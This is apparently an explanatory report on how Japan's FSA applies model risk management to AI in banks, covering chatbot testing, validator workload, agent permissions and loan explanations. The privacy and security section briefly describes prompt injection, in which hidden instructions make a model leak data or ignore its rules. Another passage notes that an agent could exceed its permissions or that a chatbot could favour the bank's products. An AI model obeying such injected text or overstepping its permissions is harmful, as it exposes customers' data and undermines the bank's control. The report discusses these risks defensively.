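Bank staff can also change the system by editing its instructions or adding a document, without anyone calling it a new model. According to *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), iason's summary of another of its own papers, the Turing Institute lists such continuous change among the new ways generative AI can fail. A bank should therefore decide in advance which edits require a retest.

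### Testing a chatbot

The example bank wants to launch its chatbot, which runs on an outside company's language model. The model risk unit limits the chatbot to questions about fees, transfer limits and account procedures, and defines an error as an answer that would mislead a customer about any of these. It counts referrals to staff separately, since a chatbot that referred every question would never make an error.

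The bank's call-centre staff get about 2% of such questions wrong. The unit decides that the chatbot must do at least as well and that the test must show this with reasonable confidence, so the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate has to be below 2%. The testers write 1,000 questions and ask each one five times in fresh sessions, which gives 5,000 answers. The chatbot gets 10 questions wrong every time and another 20 wrong in two of the five runs, a total of 90 errors:

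error rate = 90 ÷ 5,000 = 1.8%

It would be a mistake to calculate the uncertainty as if these were 5,000 independent answers, because a question that goes wrong once is likely to go wrong again. The testers instead calculate an error rate for each question and measure how much the 1,000 rates vary. Their standard deviation is 0.113:

margin = 1.96 × 0.113 ÷ √1,000 = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

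The interval therefore runs from 1.1% to 2.5%, and the chatbot fails even though its measured error rate is below 2%. Treating the answers as independent would have roughly halved the calculated margin.

Repeating the questions also helps to find the causes of the errors. The developers trace the 10 questions that always go wrong to an old price list in the document collection. The other 20 go wrong only in some runs, and asking each question only once would have missed about 12 of them. The developers delete the price list and tighten the instructions. The validators then write 1,000 new questions, because the developers have seen the old ones. This time the chatbot passes, and the second line approves it for the permitted topics, on condition that every answer cites its source and customers can switch to a human at any time.

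Six months later, the supplier announces a new version of the language model and says it will withdraw the old one in 60 days. The bank runs the second set of questions again:

| Test | Questions always wrong | Questions wrong in two of five runs | Error rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 | 20 | 1.8% | 1.1% to 2.5% | fail |
| After corrections | 4 | 15 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.5% | pass |
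| After the supplier's update | 13 | 30 | 2.5% | 1.7% to 3.3% | fail |

The new version may well be better at most other tasks, but with 40,000 questions a month, it would increase the number of misleading answers from about 400 to 1,000. The second line rejects the change, and the developers have 60 days to adapt the instructions and pass the test. If they fail, the bank will use a menu of fixed answers and its call centre instead.

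Even the approved version misleads about 400 customers a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the errors do and how easily the bank can correct them. The FSA notes that people make mistakes too and that it may be inappropriate to demand that AI never err. That is a fair point when the chatbot is handling an address change, but a much weaker one when it misstates the penalty for repaying a loan early.

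A fixed test also becomes outdated as customers ask about new products, so the lending and service departments should read a random sample of real conversations each month. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025), a conference abstract, proposes that a second language model compare sampled messages with a list of requirements and pass the doubtful ones to people. This would save time, but the second model would also need validation.

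### What the covered firms had done by 2024

None of the covered firms had described anything this thorough when the FSA published its Progress Report in December 2024. They used generative AI mostly for internal office work, and other AI for jobs such as detecting fraud and spotting borrowers whose finances were getting worse. In a box on AI models, the FSA describes five firms without naming them:

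| Firm | What it had done | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A | entered several AI models in its inventory, checked their accuracy provisionally and tried an outside validation service | validation by the second line |
| B | prepared to bring its AI models under the Principles, with developers checking accuracy | a clear framework and a validation method suited to AI |
| C | entered several AI models in its inventory and planned to test how outputs respond to stressed inputs | a settled approach to managing them through their life |
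| D | used AI only on trial | any AI model under model risk management |
| E | governed AI under separate company-wide rules | a decision on how those rules relate to model risk management |

Firms B and D show the weakness most clearly. At B, only the people who had built the models checked them, which independent validation is meant to prevent. D's reasoning that its AI was only on trial is understandable, but the FSA expects the inventory to include models under development. E may have had good controls, but its separate rules left it unclear whether anyone outside the business was testing the systems.

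The box is now two years old. In the Discussion Paper, the FSA describes institutions where independent validators check AI models before use, and one that is building a single platform to manage the performance, costs, inventory and permissions of AI agents. The FSA does not name these institutions, so they may not be among the five firms.

Banks outside Japan have had similar trouble. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) spoke with heads of model risk at ten banks and building societies working under the UK's model risk principles, and reported gaps in how they inventory, monitor and validate AI. McKinsey's survey *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* found that fewer than 30% of European banks had included generative and agentic AI in their model risk frameworks. KPMG notes that even advanced American banks still debate how to validate generative AI effectively. All three firms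 sell advice on the subject, but their accounts agree with what the FSA heard from Japanese banks.

### The burden on validators

Many bankers fear that treating every AI tool as a model would overwhelm the few people able to validate them. KPMG gives this as one reason why first-line AI or digital departments tend to lead AI management at Japanese banks. Some model risk units are not yet ready for the work, and some banks deliberately limit these units' involvement to avoid slowing AI adoption.

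The chatbot example shows that the fear is reasonable. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 83 hours to grade a test of 5,000 answers. Grading the same test for 200 AI uses would take 16,600 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people.

But the Principles do not require institutions to treat all models equally. KPMG suggests entering less critical AI in the inventory without further checks, or leaving some of it out. *Getting the GenAI balance right* (2025), an abstract on validating retrieval-based systems, argues that validation should be proportionate to the use. According to the FSA, some institutions already let departments approve low-risk internal uses with a checklist and send customer-facing ones to specialists. If only 10 of the 200 uses need the full test, the work falls to 830 hours, about half a year's work for one person.

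This deals well with the number of tools but less fully with the updates. If the supplier changes its language model four times a year, the same 10 uses need about 3,300 hours a year, or two people. Automated grading can reduce that, and so can a contract that lets the bank skip versions. Proportionality also depends on accurate ratings. The Bank of England found firms whose policies classed all AI as at least medium complexity while their inventories listed some of it as low. It also warned that a technique that is harmless in one portfolio can add up to a large risk across many. For this reason, KPMG's option of leaving out minor AI seems unwise for a covered firm. A one-line entry takes little effort, and under Principle 2 firms should record and rate every model they identify.

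### Privacy, security and misuse

A chatbot could pass every accuracy test and still reveal one customer's balance to another. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which hides instructions in a message or document to make a language model disclose information or ignore its rules. One institution told the FSA that its safeguards could not completely block hostile inputs. Critics can fairly object to relying on model risk management for these problems, because it was designed to catch bad estimates and a validator who is good at backtesting may know little about data leaks or prompt injection.

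Joe Breeden, who writes on model risk in banking, counts fraud and identity theft among the misuse risks that fall under model risk management. This goes beyond the Japanese text, where misuse mainly means the bank's own misuse of a model. A criminal who uses AI to imitate a customer's voice, for example, is not using the bank's model.

Model risk management was never meant to replace a bank's other controls. KPMG wants the model risk unit to lead and the data, legal, compliance and IT departments to help manage the risks specific to AI. The FSA calls for security, legal, compliance and model risk staff to work together, and for the bank's own testers to carry out regular attacks. The inventory gives them all the same list of systems to examine. For the chatbot, the legal department would check that the supplier is not allowed to train its models on customers' messages without the bank's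 instruction, and the security team would try to extract other people's data from it. The second line should withhold approval until both have finished.

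## What the AI Discussion Paper builds on the Principles

The Principles cover only a few large firms, and the FSA expects only those firms to have a second line that can withhold approval. Regional banks, insurers, moneylenders and fintech companies also use AI. The AI Discussion Paper, which the FSA first published in March 2025 and updated in March 2026, addresses the whole financial sector.

### Status and survey

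The Financial Services Agency's *AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.0)* (2025) has much less force than the Principles. The FSA intended it as a basis for dialogue with the industry. The paper contains neither criteria for the FSA's monitoring nor specific actions that firms must take. The FSA warned firms not to read the many problems the paper describes as conditions they must meet before adopting AI.

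Version 1.0 draws on interviews and on a survey that ran from 3 October to 15 November 2024. The FSA received responses from 130 firms, about 40% of them deposit-takers, with securities firms and insurers each making up a little over a tenth. More than 90% used AI of some kind, and of those, over 70% let general staff use generative AI. The survey was voluntary, so firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. A Bank of Japan survey of deposit-takers a few months earlier found that only about 60% used conventional AI and 30% used generative AI.

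The FSA also asked which rules firms wanted it to clarify. Personal data protection came first, followed by IT governance, the Principles and cybersecurity. The Principles ranked third even though they apply to few firms. Some respondents wanted them clarified because they knew of no established way to measure the performance of generative AI. They expected to manage it by trial and error until the authorities or private bodies wrote guidelines.

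### The advice on model risk

The FSA briefly advises firms to manage the risk of AI models as they would the risk of other models. A firm should include AI-specific risks when it assesses a model, then match its controls to the size of the risk, as under the Principles. The FSA also suggests that a firm might keep a list of the important AI models it uses, such as a model inventory.

An imaginary regional bank uses a machine-learning credit score, a fraud detector bought from a supplier and a writing assistant for staff. It would assess the harm an error in each could cause, including errors specific to AI, such as the assistant inventing a sales figure in a loan memo. It might then test the credit score every quarter, ask the supplier for the fraud detector's test results and have staff check the assistant's figures. Its list of these systems would include the person responsible for each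 and the date of the next check.

This advice changes nothing for the covered firms, which must still record every model, important or not. For other firms, it is a lighter version of the Principles with much left out. The advice goes no further than the list of models, and the paper mentions independent validation only among examples of what some firms do. A bank could follow all of the advice and still have nobody outside the business line who can stop a bad model.

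Even the list is hard to make. A firm has to survey its AI before it can decide which models are important, and respondents complained that suppliers increasingly build AI into other products, where it is difficult to track. A list confined to AI would also leave out other important models. The regional bank might list its chatbot but not the old regression that sets its provisions, although an error in the regression could cost far more. It would do better to list all its important models, which is closer to what the FSA recommended in 2021 to firms outside the Principles' scope.

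In version 1.1, the FSA kept the core of the advice but moved it from the problems that generative AI makes harder, such as explainability and bias, to a group of firm-wide issues that includes data management, staff training and the choice of suppliers. The move makes sense because a firm needs one inventory and one rating scale for all its AI. The only substantial addition to the advice is an example of how one institution plans to oversee AI agents. Version 1.1 clarifies the Principles much less than it clarifies the use of personal data, on which it includes experts' views on four specific questions, such as whether a firm must tell customers that it will train a model on their data.

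### Customer-facing AI

Most of the new material in version 1.1 comes from the FSA AI Public-Private Forum, which met from June to December 2025. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026), participants discussed how firms use AI, how they manage its risks and where they need clarity on how regulations apply. At the time of the FSA's survey, hardly any firms used generative AI to serve customers directly. By the time of the forum, some offered such services within narrow limits or were preparing to. In August 2025, one firm introduced a generative AI avatar that answers enquiries and handles procedures such as changes of address.

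The firms had arrived at fairly similar ideas about how to make these services safer. In its newsletter, the FSA sorts them into four parts:

| Part | Practices that firms described or were considering | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | control answers through instructions and retrieved documents; block improper statements, such as a promise that an investment will make money; test these controls before launch | 3 (development) and 6 (validation) |
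| Explanation to customers | warn at the start that AI is answering and may be wrong; show sources; use diagrams or video; check that the customer has understood before moving on; offer a human at any time | none |
| Monitoring | keep logs of riskier conversations; contact customers who received a bad answer; check whether the AI favours certain products | 5 (ongoing monitoring) |
| Governance | involve top management; train staff; match controls to the use; set goals and revise the controls as AI changes | 1 (governance) |

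The AI Discussion Paper's main addition to the Principles is explanation to customers. The Principles deal with the people inside a bank who build, check and use models. A customer talking to a chatbot has no model document to consult, so the bank has to put the warnings in the conversation. Warnings alone are a weak safeguard because people click past them. Checking the customer's understanding at each stage takes more work but probably prevents more harm.

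The check for favoured products is also a new kind of check, because an accurate answer can still serve the bank better than the customer. Suppose the example bank lets its chatbot recommend investment funds, and the chatbot makes 2,000 recommendations in a month. The bank's own funds make up 30% of the funds suitable for these customers, so a neutral chatbot would recommend them about 600 times. The bank's chatbot recommends them 1,100 times. This doesn't prove bias, because the bank's funds may be cheaper, but the bank should find out why. Nobody would notice the pattern by reading conversations one at a time.

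None of these practices is compulsory, but the FSA plans to refer to them when firms consult it about using AI, so they will probably have more influence than examples usually do. For instance, a bank that wants to launch an investment chatbot without keeping logs should be prepared to justify that decision.

Firms also have to decide which uses need this much work. They can save time by having departments assess low-risk internal uses with a checklist and sending only the riskier ones to specialists. But the department that wants the tool then makes the first judgement, and it may prefer to avoid checks. A sensible compromise would be for the second line to write the checklist and review a sample of the completed forms.

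### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents typically use a language model to decide what to do next. Forum participants hoped that several agents working together could automate many financial processes, and some saw this as a way to cope with labour shortages. One institution was building a platform to manage its agents' life cycle, performance, costs, inventory and permissions.

The Principles already call for performance monitoring and an inventory, but agents make the monitoring harder. Suppose an agent prepares loan renewals in 20 steps, from collecting the borrower's accounts to filling in the approval form. It gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent:

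share of renewals without an error = 0.99²⁰ = 0.82

Almost one renewal in five contains a mistake, although every step looks reliable. The bank therefore needs to measure errors in finished renewals as well as in individual steps. It also needs to watch costs, because suppliers often charge by use and an agent that keeps repeating a failed step could run up a large bill. Managing the life cycle includes switching off unneeded agents, since a forgotten agent may still have access to customers' data.

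Agents differ most from ordinary models in their permissions. A credit score has no effect until a person or another program acts on it, while an agent connected to the loan system might be able to change a borrower's credit limit itself. The bank could let the agent read accounts and draft the form but not submit it. The second line could make this limit a condition of approval, and a platform that controls permissions could enforce it technically, which is safer than relying on an instruction that the agent may misinterpret. The institution described its platform to the forum before finishing it, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

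### How closely the lines can work together

Because AI develops so fast, one institution involves its systems department and second line in each project from the start. It told the forum that it was also considering whether to clearly separate the business and control units when assessing risk, a question the FSA reports but does not settle.

Second-line validators learn more about a system if they are involved while it is being built. If they first see a chatbot a week before launch, they will be under pressure to approve it, and any change they demand will be expensive. Other participants wanted more expertise in the first line, because business staff are likely to notice a problem first, and wanted data scientists to work closer to the business. All of these changes bring the people who build AI closer to the people who check it.

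A validator who attends project meetings for six months may suggest much of the design and then be reluctant to find fault with it. Someone independent still has to review any validation work that developers do.

The second line should probably set the standard and leave the system's design to the developers. For the example bank's chatbot, it could tell the developers on the first day that the error rate must be below 2% and that outdated price lists are a common cause of errors, but it should not write the chatbot's instructions or choose its documents. The validators should not share their test questions until the end, and a colleague who did not work on the project should decide whether to approve it. A bank with only two people in its risk department can't do all of this, but it could pay an outside reviewer to check its few high-risk uses, or at least have internal audit examine them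 after launch.

### Explaining a loan decision

Independent reviewers also need enough information to reconstruct what the AI did. The wording of version 1.1 is unusually firm on this point. When a bank uses AI for an important decision such as whether to lend, the FSA writes that the bank itself needs to be able to verify and explain that the decision was reasonable. Depending on the kind of AI, this involves knowing:

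- what data the AI learned from
- what data it consulted, if it retrieves documents
- what prompt it received
- whether the bank's recording and monitoring of its outputs work

Suppose the example bank refuses a loan after a language model has summarised the applicant's accounts and reported falling sales. A reviewer might discover from these records that the system had retrieved the accounts of another company with a similar name, a mistake that might not be apparent from a plausible summary alone.

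The records are less useful for telling applicants why the bank turned them down. A bank could keep all the training data and every output of a machine-learning score and still not know whether debt or late payments were the deciding factor. In version 1.0, the FSA wrote that consumers need an adequate explanation when a firm uses AI to make a decision that disadvantages them. It cited 2023 guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which required lenders to give accurate and specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex the model. The FSA dropped both points from the explainability passage in version 1.1, and notes elsewhere in the paper that in 2025 the United States withdrew a circular from the bureau on AI credit decisions.

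The FSA accepts that a complete explanation is extremely difficult for generative AI. It asks firms to give customers and staff the information that is necessary and technically possible, and to aim for explanations that satisfy them. One firm feared that its branches would ignore an AI-generated list of sales prospects if they could not see the reasons for the choices, and another added a column of reasons to its list. Showing reasons helps, but a satisfying reason can be wrong, as the Bank of England's tests of explanation tools showed. For a loan decision, the bank should also check that changing the factor given as the reason changes the result.

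### The FSA's policy on new rules

The passage on explanations creates no new legal duty. The FSA's policy is technology-neutral, so existing laws, guidelines and principles apply whether or not a firm uses AI. If a broker's chatbot recommends a fund, for example, the FSA would apply the same general test as for a human salesperson to decide whether this counts as soliciting an investor.

When a rule is unclear, the FSA tries to clarify it so that firms do not hold back unnecessarily. For example, one rule restricts securities firms from sharing non-public information with their parents and subsidiaries. Some participants in the forum wondered whether they had to remove such information from recorded customer conversations before giving the recordings to a subsidiary that was developing an AI system. The FSA answered that an existing exception for maintaining and managing computer systems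 also covers development, provided the department doing the work has proper safeguards against leaks.

In its *Publication of AI Discussion Paper* (2025), the FSA also warns firms of a "risk of inaction", meaning that firms left behind by technology may eventually offer worse services. This is a strong argument for building a better fraud detector, because criminals will exploit the old one, but a weaker argument for rushing out an investment chatbot when customers can still talk to staff.

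If the FSA finds a serious gap in the rules, it will first consider revising principles or guidelines. It has not ruled out legislation, but would reserve it for problems that firms can't be expected to solve voluntarily. The Principles are an obvious candidate for revision. For example, the FSA could add permissions for agents or explain what counts as adequate validation of a chatbot.

Singapore has moved faster than Japan towards formal guidance. Its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published an information paper on AI model risk management in December 2024, the same month as the FSA's Progress Report. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions, which the FSA still described as a draft in March 2026. Japan has no close equivalent, so a regional bank has to work out its own rules from the Principles and the Discussion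 Paper.

Dedicated guidelines would give smaller firms a clearer answer, which many respondents to the FSA's survey wanted. The FSA objects that fixed rules may soon be out of date. It favours "agile governance", in which firms set goals and repeatedly revise their controls as technology and public attitudes change. That is a fair argument, but a regulator that relies on it also has to update its own advice quickly. The FSA changed its advice on model risk very little in a year when banks went from using generative AI in internal assistants to serving customers with it.

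Some of the FSA's later work concerns other risks. On 24 April 2026, financial services minister Katayama met the heads of the three megabanks' main banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japan Exchange Group to discuss cyberattacks that use AI (Financial Services Agency, 2026). She wanted institutions to learn of weaknesses in their software and repair them faster. In September the FSA launched a forum on blockchain-based finance. *Financial Services Agency Launches "On-Chain Finance Forum for the AI Era"* (Gehrke, 2026) links it to AI agents that trade across borders without human intervention. Agents that can spend money would make controlling permissions much more urgent.

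Two other developments could do more to fill the gaps in the advice on model risk. In version 1.1, the FSA announced a trial in which regional banks would use generative AI to answer customers' questions and help staff read companies' accounts. It plans to assess these uses for legal and compliance problems and publish what it learns, which could give small firms the worked examples they lack. By October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had completed a report on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*. The FSA has said it will consult the board's publications when it considers measures for Japan.
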